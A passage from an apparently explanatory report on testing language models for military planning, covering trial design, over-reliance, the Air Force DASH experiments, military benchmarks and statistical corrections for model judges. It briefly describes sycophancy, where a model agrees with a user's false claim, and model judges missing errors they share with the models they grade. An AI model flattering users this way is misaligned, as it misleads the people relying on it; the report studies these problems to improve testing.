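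O'Brien suggests several kinds of factors for language models. The human factors include expertise, mental workload and deadlines. The user's request may contain jargon, typing errors, several instructions at once or a mistaken assumption. Documents vary in file type, scan quality, age and authority, and some convey meaning through maps, tables or colour that a program may fail to read. An answer may depend on a single page or on several contradictory documents. O'Brien also lists task success and completion time, with and without the model, among the human factors. It is better to treat these as results and the presence of the model as the factor.

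Some of the suggestions target sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. O'Brien recommends including questions whose correct answer is "no", questions containing a false claim, and questions that the document store can't answer, so the model should reply "I don't know". In the brigade trial, the officer playing the commander could ask the staff to confirm that a bridge will carry tanks when an engineer has reported that it won't. A busy captain would then type the commander's question, including the false claim, into the model, as might happen in a real headquarters.

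O'Brien's tables contain more than 40 factors. Even 20 factors with two levels each would produce over a million combinations, so testers have to choose the few that matter most. They can save effort by varying some factors within a session. For example, half the reports in each scenario could be clean text and half poor scans or outdated copies, so every staff encounters both.

### Errors, time and workload

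The main measure is the number of errors that reach the commander, in the briefing or the written plan. The count includes the staff's own errors as well as the model's, because a model that saves drafting time may free officers to catch more of their own mistakes or distract them from doing so. Expert graders count the errors without knowing which staffs had the model, so the testers first remove any formatting that would reveal it.

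The trial should measure the time from the start of the session until the staff has a plan it is willing to brief, including time spent checking. If a program generates ten plans in eight seconds but an officer needs five minutes to check each one, the work takes 50 minutes, whereas a staff working without the program takes 16 minutes to write three. A staff using the program may sensibly check only the best two or three plans, and the trial would show whether it does.

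Testers can measure workload with a questionnaire straight after each session, on which participants rate things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People's ratings can reflect how much they liked the software, so the testers also need a measure of behaviour. They could send routine radio messages throughout the session and count how many the staff misses. If the staff with the model produces a slightly better plan but misses twice as many messages as the staff without it, the commander may prefer to do without the model.

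### Over-reliance and how to test for it

The Patriot air defence system was a mature weapon with decades of testing when, in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry recount that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their operators had become used to trusting the system. A Defense Science Board task force later found that when the system's assumptions failed, the operators had no way to question its output.

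Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even conscientious people can develop it. If a model gets one statement in a hundred wrong, an officer who checks 200 statements will find about two errors and soon learn that checking rarely turns up a mistake. Haste makes over-reliance worse. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation of Lavender, a system that flagged people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes parts of the investigation. Officers put the system's error rate at 10 percent, and the magazine reported that human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision.

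People can also rely on a machine too little. In one test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Such distrust would improve the results of a trial that counted only the machine errors that users accepted.

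To measure how well staffs check the model's output, the testers hold a third session in which all twelve staffs use the model on a new scenario. Software replaces ten passages in the output each staff receives with wrong ones the testers prepared. The best source for these is mistakes the model made in rehearsals, because invented ones may be too obvious. If the staffs catch 72 of the 120 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 percent. The testers must also count how many correct passages the staffs reject, since a staff that rejected everything would catch every error. Planted errors belong in a separate session because they would unfairly raise the error count for staffs with the model in the main comparison.

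An officer may mark a passage as doubtful and, with ten minutes left, put it in the plan anyway, so the testers trace each wrong passage to see whether the staff used it. They also need to know whether the model's error caused the officer's mistake or the officer would have made the same mistake alone. To find out, they can have the officer write down answers to some questions before seeing the model's. Switching from a right answer to the model's wrong one indicates over-reliance, while keeping a wrong answer after seeing the model's right one indicates under-reliance. Writing an answer first probably makes people think harder than they normally would, so the testers should do this for only a few questions.

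This part of the trial has the least public evidence behind it. CSIS mentions a study in which software developers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools, so we can't assume that such help saves time. But the study doesn't measure how often a staff officer catches a false sentence in a fluent estimate, and accounts of the military's own experiments don't include that figure either.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

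The nearest public equivalents to the brigade trial are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events in Las Vegas, software teams write AI tools for one part of the planning process. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, try the tools in simulated combat. Col. John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the sprints, said they were meant to find out whether AI was ready, how much more development industry's tools needed, and how good the results were. He included language models among the techniques that had brought improvements (Osborn, 2026).

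At the first sprint, in April 2025, four companies and one Air Force team built tools to help battle managers identify actions they could take against, or in support of, something on the battlefield. The battle managers first worked a scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the service's own account, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions as the people alone.

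Everyone followed the order in the top row of the brigade table, so practice may account for some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain a seven-fold change by itself. The Air Force also reported that errors in the machines' answers were "on par with human error". That comparison doesn't cover how many errors remained after the battle managers had looked at the answers.

The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using tools from seven software teams. A research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected data on performance, workload and teamwork. The brigade trial needs much the same measures, but the published results mostly cover speed and quantity. Two companies'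 tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Ohlund said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said the tools generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was 400 times faster per plan. The figures may refer to different tools or tasks. Both measure how quickly software generates options, but a commander needs to know how soon the staff will have a plan it can defend.

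Accounts of quality differed too. The department said the software was as accurate as people, but Claude said some of the plans weren't completely viable. The War Zone reported his example, a plan that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. A tired battle manager could easily miss such an error, so testers should plant similar ones.

In the third sprint, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel and the AI tools drew up courses of action, which are outline plans for problems such as a strike or the protection of a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's plans. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the tools took less than one.

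Henley doesn't explain who judged the plans, what made a plan valid, or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) attributes the evaluation to the Air Force without describing the method. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure covers the human plans in general. The gap would probably have been smaller if the Air Force had compared its best human team with the average tool.

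Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour. Most knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents and work with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company with the best tool had reformatted this briefing material in advance, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the narratives so that its software could read them. Somebody in a field unit would have to do that work, so a trial should count the time it takes.

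More importantly for an operational test, the two percentages compare machines with people and don't measure the share of valid plans from people using the tools. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, and said that they had increased her trust. Trust is useful if it rises only for the good outputs. The brigade trial's planted errors would show whether it also rose for the bad ones.

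At a May 2026 event in the series, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool into one sequence. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the gain. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that showed companies and operators live performance figures for each run. This is an excellent way to improve a tool, but people who can see their scores during a test may change how they work.

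The DASH experiments are best understood as developmental testing with unusually suitable users, though they meet some of the standard for an operational test. The participants were real battle managers, and the scenarios put them under time pressure against a simulated enemy. But the team that organised the sprints is also developing the command system that the tools would plug into, and the host squadron entered its own software team. The Air Force's operational test agency isn't among the partners the service names. The organisers also had to simulate some conditions by hand, such as weather in the third sprint. Ohlund said none of the tools in that sprint was ready for operational use, so it would have been odd to certify them.

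### The clinicians' pilot

The Pentagon's AI office and a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, tested language models with a larger group, as described in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*. In this red-team exercise, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts looked for ways to make three well-known models fail at summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. The participants used fictional cases, and the organisers hid the models' names from them. The exercise produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases, some related to patients' demographics.

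The pilot doesn't meet the standard of an operational test, although the participants were close to the intended users and masking the models was good practice. A doctor trying to provoke a biased answer behaves differently from a doctor with a full waiting room who wants a summary. The department hasn't said how many exchanges produced the 800 findings, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. It also didn't report a comparison with clinicians working without a model. The exercise was better suited to finding faults for testers to plant in a later trial, and the office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets.

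### Too slow, too small and too artificial?

A department that wants new models within 30 days of release may see little use in a trial that takes longer. With four staffs working at a time, the brigade trial's three sessions would take nine working days, plus time for training, grading and the gaps between sessions. The whole trial would take about a month if the scenarios already exist, and considerably longer if the testers must write them first. The DASH series shows that a service can bring operators, software and researchers together for two weeks several times a year. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because operators bypass tools whose failings nobody has identified.

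*How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* (Levinson, 2025) proposes a much cheaper method than a full trial. Levinson, a Space Force officer and former technology executive, would have each small unit appoint one subject expert to build a fixed set of 20 to 50 examples for each use of the model. The expert would rerun the set whenever the model or its instructions changed, score the answers in a spreadsheet, and restore the earlier version if quality fell. Units could and should start doing this almost at once. But the expert checks for errors without time pressure, so the scores won't show which errors a hurried staff would miss. The method can quickly show that a model has got worse, but measuring the effect on the staff's work requires a full trial.

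Twelve staffs are a small sample. The crossover design helps by keeping lasting differences between them from affecting the comparison, and the trial should detect a large change in planning time or in common errors. It can't rule out a rare and disastrous error. More staffs would help, but brigade staffs are scarce and have other work. The trial's 96 participants are far fewer than the cavalry squadron and infantry battalion that the Army assembled at Fort Hood to try out its new armoured carrier.

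The complaint about volunteers is fair and applies to the clinicians' pilot, whose organisers invited people who had expressed interest. These people may know more about language models than their colleagues, or dislike them more. Ordering whole staffs to take part removes most of this bias, but staff who know testers are watching will probably still check the model's work more carefully than usual, so the catch rate is likely to be higher in a trial than in normal use.

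Vendor staff distort a trial in a different way. DefenseScoop observed that at the second DASH sprint, software developers often sat beside the battle managers, and some ran through the simulation themselves while airmen coached them. That arrangement was sensible for early development, when changes are cheap and CNAS recommends bringing operators and developers together. In an operational test, however, a developer who explains a confusing answer or suggests a better question becomes part of the system being tested. The existing rule for weapons, which limits contractors to the roles they would fill in real operations, works just as well for language models. A company engineer should take part in the trial only if the company will station one in every brigade headquarters. Otherwise, the staff should have to rely on the manual and the help desk.

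## How can testers score answers when no agreed right answer exists?

The graders in the brigade trial count the errors in each plan, so they must agree on what an error is. Testers score an output against a correct answer, called the ground truth. This is easy to establish for a missile, because testers can define a hit before the launch, perhaps as an impact within three metres of the target, and measure the distance afterwards.

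Testers may be able to score only some of a language model's work against known right answers. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) describes a department that fine-tunes a model to fill in internal documents. Testers can check the names in the fixed fields against the records, but the long blocks of free text need a different method. Testers therefore have to sort the tasks before scoring them.

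### Doctrine questions

Scoring doctrine questions is most like scoring a missile test, because manuals contain the right answers. For example, a manual lists all six steps of the dynamic targeting process. Testers write an answer key, note the paragraph that supports each answer, and mark the replies right or wrong. Software can mark multiple-choice answers.

An answer key may contain mistakes from the start, and it goes out of date when the manual changes. Graders who follow it strictly will also reject good answers that its writer didn't think of. More importantly, a high score is evidence that the model knows the manual, but not that it can plan. A model that can recite the six steps may still recommend the wrong target.

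### Summaries

Graders can score a summary against the documents the model summarised. They split the summary into single statements and look for support for each one in the documents. They also need to count omissions, because a one-sentence summary could contain no errors and still leave out most of what the commander needs. Before they see any summaries, they list the facts the commander needs. If one of a summary's 20 statements is unsupported and three of the 12 listed facts are missing, the testers report that 5 percent of its statements were unsupported and 25 percent of the facts were missing.

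This work is slow, so developers often use automatic measures. ROUGE, one of the measures Chandrasekaran and colleagues list, counts how many words a summary shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "The bridge will not carry tanks" and the model writes "The bridge will carry tanks". The model's sentence contains five of the reference's six words, or 83 percent, even though it has the opposite meaning.

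Human graders who check a summary against its sources would catch that error, but this check doesn't reveal whether a source is false. If the enemy has planted a false report, a summary that repeats it faithfully gets full marks. Graders also need to weight errors by importance because a summary, unlike a missile that either hits or misses, can get 19 statements right and the only important one wrong.

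### Forecasts

If a model forecasts whether an enemy brigade will cross a river by Friday, testers will know the answer on Friday. They can ask the model for a probability and calculate a Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the brigade crosses and 0.49 if it doesn't. If brigades cross in one case out of ten, a model can average 0.09 by always answering "10 percent" without analyzing any of the cases, so testers should compare the average score of the model they are testing with that baseline.

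Unlike a missile test, a forecast can take months to score, and by then the department may have replaced the model. Testers could use past events instead, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. Forecasts can also change the events they predict. If a commander responds to a warning of an enemy crossing by shelling the site, the enemy may stay where it is, and testers will count a good warning as an error.

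### Plans and judgments

No manual or later event can settle whether a plan was the best one available. Two experienced colonels may choose different crossing sites because they accept different risks. Testers usually turn to a blind panel, like the brigade trial's graders, in which several experts grade each plan separately. A statistic such as Fleiss' kappa then measures how far the experts agree beyond what chance would produce:

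κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each reviewer rejects 10 percent of the plans, and any two reviewers give the same verdict on 90 percent of them. Two reviewers who rejected plans at random at that rate would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A low kappa may mean that the experts disagree about tactics or that the grading instructions are vague. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, since officers who attended the same school may share a mistaken view.

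Experts often find it easier to compare two plans than to grade one. Testers can convert the experts' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each source of plans a strength, and a source with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a / (a + b). If staff A beats staff B two-thirds of the time, and B beats C two-thirds of the time, their strengths are in the ratio 4:2:1, and A should beat C 80 percent of the time. If the experts usually prefer C to A instead, no single scale fits their judgments. Paired comparison also produces only a ranking, so the better of two plans may still be disastrous. Reviewers may also prefer a plan just because it is longer or neater.

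A wargame's result looks more like a hit or a miss, because the brigade either takes the town or doesn't. But a bad plan can win by luck or against a weak opponent, so testers need to play each plan many times. The result also depends on the rules. If the game has no civilians, shelling the town carries no penalty. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about tests based on the video game StarCraft II, which has no equivalent of the laws of war.

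The method that takes the least work is to ask several models the same question and compare their answers. If two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a person should look at the case. Agreement is weaker evidence because models can make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 15 models in which pairs of models wrongly agreed on 13.3 percent of false claims. A person must therefore also check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree.

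### EdgeRunner 20B

EdgeRunner AI makes language models that troops can run on a laptop without a network connection. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (October 2025) describe how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly released weights, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, on four sets of military questions.

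Language models helped to write three of the sets, and three US Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience vetted them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth from scratch. A model judge, meaning a second language model that grades the first one's output, then compared each reply with the answer key. Both models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before answering. The table shows EdgeRunner's results against GPT-5 at the same setting:

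| Test set | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

This is a strong result for a model that fits on a laptop, and it makes a good case for further testing. It doesn't establish parity, though, because a tie means only that the test didn't detect a difference. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner made 32 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the medic questions and 39 percent more on the cyber questions, but both count as ties because the uncertainty was so large. At the high setting, it made about 69 percent more errors on the medic questions, which was too large a difference to count as a tie. To show parity, the company would have to say in advance how large a gap it considers unimportant, then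 show that the real gap is smaller.

FitzGerald and colleagues withhold the absolute scores, which an army would need when choosing a model for medics. Without them, readers can't tell whether a third more errors means 4 wrong answers in 100 instead of 3, or 40 instead of 30.

The three vetted sets came from the same automated process as the training data, although the company changed the instructions and removed questions that closely matched training records. EdgeRunner had therefore been trained on similar questions, while GPT-5 presumably hadn't. All three of EdgeRunner's wins were on these sets, and none were on the set that a person wrote. But that set had only 142 questions, so it could have revealed only a large difference.

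The company doesn't report checking the judge's scores against those of human graders, and some questions leave much of the scoring to the judge's discretion. One published example asks how artillery can return fire while the enemy is jamming communications. The answer key lists four measures, including manual gunnery and backup communications. An officer could give a sound answer that names three of them and adds one not in the key, and the judge would have to decide how to score it.

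The company states how much human work went into each set and acknowledges that AI assistance may have left some bias in them. It also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the model's general abilities and found a significant loss in only one of 18 comparisons. The military test sets are private for national security reasons, but service members and government civilians can ask to audit them.

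An independent tester should take up that offer, but would also need new questions that the developer has never seen, as the Pentagon's AI manual requires for the models it covers. People should regrade a sample of the judge's decisions. Medics and infantry officers should also try the whole product, including the document search that the published tests left out.

### SALUTE and WARBENCH

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) built both a military model and a benchmark from public American doctrine and defence news. The South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems provided 96 percent of the funding and employs three of the authors. A language model wrote 8,163 questions with reference answers and converted nearly all of them to multiple choice. GPT-5 then filtered both sets, leaving 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones.

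The fine-tuned model answered 86 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 72 percent for its base model and 92 percent for GPT-5. On the open questions, a model judge gave the three models 65, 56 and 72 points out of 100, respectively. Fine-tuning helped this small model, but not enough to match GPT-5, a much stronger general-purpose model. As with EdgeRunner, the test questions came from the same process as the training questions, which probably favoured the fine-tuned model.

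SALUTE has better human checks than EdgeRunner. Five practitioners from a defence company audited 400 questions and accepted them all, with kappas between 0.80 and 0.98. The kappas measure agreement on whether the questions were sound, not on whether a model had answered them well. Two evaluators with defence experience also graded three models' replies to 100 questions, and their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. That is good enough for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge accepted, because a judge that added ten points to every correct score would still rank the answers perfectly.

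Park and colleagues couldn't easily test their model on other military benchmarks. One benchmark's developers keep it closed so that models can't learn the questions, and another is open only to eligible government and allied personnel. Secrecy keeps a test useful for longer but prevents outsiders from checking the questions or repeating the results.

For WARBENCH, published in March 2026, Li and colleagues wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine general-purpose models to propose a course of action in each. Three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists. For proportionality, the checklist compares the expected military advantage with the likely harm to civilians. Three model judges applied the checklists and decided the legal points by majority vote. They also scored each plan's choice of targets, use of forces, timing and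 protection of friendly troops.

In early 2026, legal compliance ranged from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Claude also had the best tactical score, 0.84 out of 1, but that score fell to 0.48 when the researchers replaced 40 percent of the intelligence with contradictory reports.

The checklists are the best idea in WARBENCH, because they break a question with no agreed answer into smaller ones that experts can settle. In a check on 27 scenarios, five model judges matched the human experts' verdict 89 percent of the time on average with the checklists and 71 percent without them. The check was small, and the published percentages imply that only 13 of the plans were lawful, so wrongly flagging one of them would change a judge's false-alarm rate by almost eight percentage points.

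A plan can also satisfy every item on a checklist and fail for a reason the checklist's writers didn't foresee. Military lawyers are the right people to define proportionality, but it's less obvious that they should define good timing for an attack. All three judges were among the nine models tested, so they helped grade their own plans.

### Correcting for a model judge's mistakes

A model judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, so testers will want to use one. They can correct for its mistakes if they know two things about it: the share of real errors it catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

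error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose the judge marks 8 percent of answers wrong, catches 80 percent of real errors and wrongly flags 3 percent of good answers. The estimated error rate is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 6.5 percent. If 65 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge catches 52 of them and also flags 28 of the 935 good ones, for a total of 80, which matches the 8 percent it marked wrong.

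When errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If that rate were 5 percent instead of 3, the estimate would fall to 4 percent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes applying the correction to a judge that measured how often reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism. The correction mattered most where the uncorrected rates were low, at around 5 to 8 percent.

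Testers estimate the judge's two rates by having people label a sample of the answers it grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how uncertainty about those rates carries over into the final estimate. With the figures above, testers who want the error rate to within two percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, need about 610 randomly chosen human-labelled answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number. If people did all the grading, about 580 answers would be enough, so the judge would save no human work.

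Lee and colleagues found much the same when they tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None of the judges was accurate enough to give a more precise result than direct grading with the same number of human labels. But a judge that caught 95 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 1 percent of good answers would need only about 130 labels.

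Testers can also get more out of a mediocre judge with another method, which *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes. They start with the error rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjust it:

error rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

The weight λ is larger when the judge's decisions track the human ones closely. Suppose people find that 7 percent of the labelled answers are wrong, while the judge flags 9 percent of those answers and 8 percent of answers overall. The labelled sample was probably a little harder than the rest, and a λ of 0.6 lowers the estimate to 6.4 percent. For the judge in the example, this method needs only about 300 labels, but testers must draw the labelled answers at random from the test itself. Lee and colleagues show that such methods give biased results if errors are more common in the labelled sample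 than in the test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction does not.

### When the judge and the model share errors

The Rogan–Gladen correction works only if the judge catches the same share of errors in the test as in the labelled sample. Suppose testers measured the 80 percent catch rate on an older model's answers, but the new model has the same base as the judge, and both learned the same outdated range for an enemy missile. The judge will pass that mistake every time. If its catch rate has fallen to 40 percent and it still flags 8 percent of answers, the true error rate is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.40 − 0.03), or 13.5 percent, but the testers would report 6.5 percent.

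According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a correction based on the previous version's figures can make close comparisons between versions worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a similar bias when testers use one set of judge error rates for several models. Testers can avoid this by having people label fresh answers from the version under test. These people will also find errors that the judge misses because it shares them with the model, provided they don't look up the answers with a similar model. The smaller the share of errors the judge catches, the more labels testers will need.

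Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one dataset. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1 percent of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

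The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap between models with the same developer or base architecture. Using a judge with a different base is therefore sensible, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company. Mixing strong judges with weaker ones gave more independent evidence, but the majority verdict of the three strong judges alone was slightly more accurate on that dataset, at 93.3 percent against 91.5 percent for the mixed panel.

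### What to report when experts disagree

If experts still disagree about a plan after careful grading, testers should report the spread of their scores as well as the average. An average of six out of ten could come from five reviewers who all gave a six, or from three nines, a two and a one. In the second case, a commander would want to know why two of the five thought the plan was terrible. The same panel should also grade plans from staffs working without the model. If they disagree just as much about those plans, the dispute is probably about tactics rather than the model.

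In their review, Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that aggregate scores can hide particular weaknesses, so testers should report results for each type of task separately. They also found no standard way to measure whether a test is thorough enough, and little research on testing whole systems in operation.

Experts who can't agree on the best crossing site will usually agree that some errors disqualify a plan, such as sending tanks over a bridge that can't carry them or giving orders to a unit that doesn't exist. Each reviewer should first mark such errors alone. The reviewers should then look together at everything that any of them marked and vote again, because some may have missed errors that others caught. If each of five reviewers independently spots a disqualifying error 90 percent of the time, all five will spot it only 59 percent of the time.

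Suppose all five reviewers find a disqualifying error in six of 200 plans after the second vote, and at least one reviewer finds such an error in 30 plans, including those six. The testers should report both rates, 3 percent and 15 percent. The 3 percent rate is the closest equivalent to a missile's miss rate. Some qualified officers would refuse to carry out the plans in the other 12 percent, and others would accept them, so the testers should describe the disputed errors and let the commander decide which are acceptable.

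## How many tasks must a model pass before its failure rate is known?

If graders find a disqualifying error in six of 200 plans, the failure rate in that sample is 3 percent. The rate in use could plausibly be from about 1 to 6 percent, because another 200 plans could give a different count. Testing more tasks narrows this range. To show with 90 percent confidence that a model succeeds on at least 99 percent of its tasks, testers need 230 passes without a failure, and considerably more if the tasks resemble each other.

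### The zero-failure test

Suppose a model succeeds on each task with probability R, and the tasks are independent, so the result on one doesn't change the chances on the next. The probability of passing n tasks in a row is Rⁿ. For confidence C, testers choose n so that a model that only just misses the requirement has at most a 1 − C chance of passing them all:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of tasks, rounded up:

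n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a 95 percent success rate and 90 percent confidence, this is −2.303 / −0.0513, or 44.9, so testers need 45 tasks. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, derive the same formula for devices that detect hidden contraband. The table also shows how long one expert would need to score the shorter test at 15 minutes a task:

| Required success rate | Tasks, no failures allowed | Tasks, one failure allowed | Scoring time, no failures allowed |
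|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 77 | 11 hours |
| 99% | 230 | 388 | 58 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 3,889 | 576 hours |

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but it rejects many good models. A model that succeeds 99 percent of the time has only a 64 percent chance of passing 45 tasks in a row. With 77 tasks and one failure allowed, its chance rises to 82 percent, while a 95 percent model still has less than a 10 percent chance. Testers must choose how many failures to allow in advance. If they decide to add 32 tasks only after seeing one failure in the first 45, a 95 percent model's overall chance of passing rises to about 15 percent.

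Weapon testers do a similar calculation for breakdowns, often using the "three times rule" described by STAT COE (2013), a defence centre for test statistics. To show a given average time between failures with 80 percent confidence, they run the system for three times that long and allow at most one failure. For a model allowed to fail on 5 percent of tasks, the equivalent is 60 tasks with at most one failure. The rule is easy to remember, but a system that fails half as often as allowed would still fail the test about 44 percent of the time.

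High scores on short tests are weaker evidence than they look. A system that gets 29 of 30 answers right scores 97 percent, but Gilliam and colleagues calculate that this shows a success rate above 95 percent with only 44 percent confidence. Even a perfect score on EdgeRunner's 142 cyber questions would only show a success rate above about 98.4 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The usual formula for error bars doesn't help, because it gives a margin of zero after a perfect score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

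### Why prompts are not independent trials

O'Brien says prompts can be counted as passes and failures only if they are independent and interchangeable. Interchangeable prompts are similar enough in difficulty and conditions to count together. Military test questions will often not be independent because they come in groups.

Suppose testers write 48 scenarios with 20 tasks each, or 960 tasks in all. In a river-crossing scenario, all 20 tasks use the same map and reports, so a model that misreads the map may fail several at once. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula from survey research for how much information such grouping costs:

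design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same scenario. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 960 tasks measure the failure rate about as precisely as 200 independent ones. By this estimate, even 960 straight passes would not show a 99 percent pass rate, which requires 230 independent passes. This is a cautious approximation for a zero-failure test, because the exact answer depends on how the failures cluster.

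Adding tasks to the same scenarios hardly helps. Twenty tasks from one scenario are worth about four independent ones, and no number of tasks from that scenario would be worth more than 1/ρ, or five, where ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. Adding scenarios works much better. With five tasks per scenario, the design effect falls to 1.8, so 415 tasks across 83 scenarios would be worth 230 independent tasks, although somebody would have to write the 35 extra scenarios.

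Testers have to estimate ρ from their own results because it varies widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect of grouping on three public tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the true margin of error was 3.05 times what the usual formula gave. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so the test's 9,622 questions were equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. The standard corrections also need many groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50.

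Grouping can also weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system in which four language models turn written descriptions into formal engineering models, revising them until they meet a standard. All 604 cases eventually passed, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence for that mix of models and prompts. But if each prompt went to all four models, there were only 151 different prompts. In the worst case, if all four models always passed or failed together on a prompt, the limit would be about 2 percent.

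### What repeated runs measure

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers also need to measure how much its answers vary. If it fails a prompt on 10 percent of runs, a single run will miss the problem 90 percent of the time, and three runs will miss it 73 percent of the time. Testers need 22 runs for a 90 percent chance of seeing it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small Google model, run 100 times per prompt, gave harmful answers about 5.5 percent of the time even at a temperature of zero.

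Repeating a prompt measures only the randomness in the model's answers to that prompt. If a model answers one question about a bridge correctly 45 times in a row, testers have good evidence that it can answer that question, but they know no more about how it will answer a question about another bridge. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore treats all the runs of one question as a single group.

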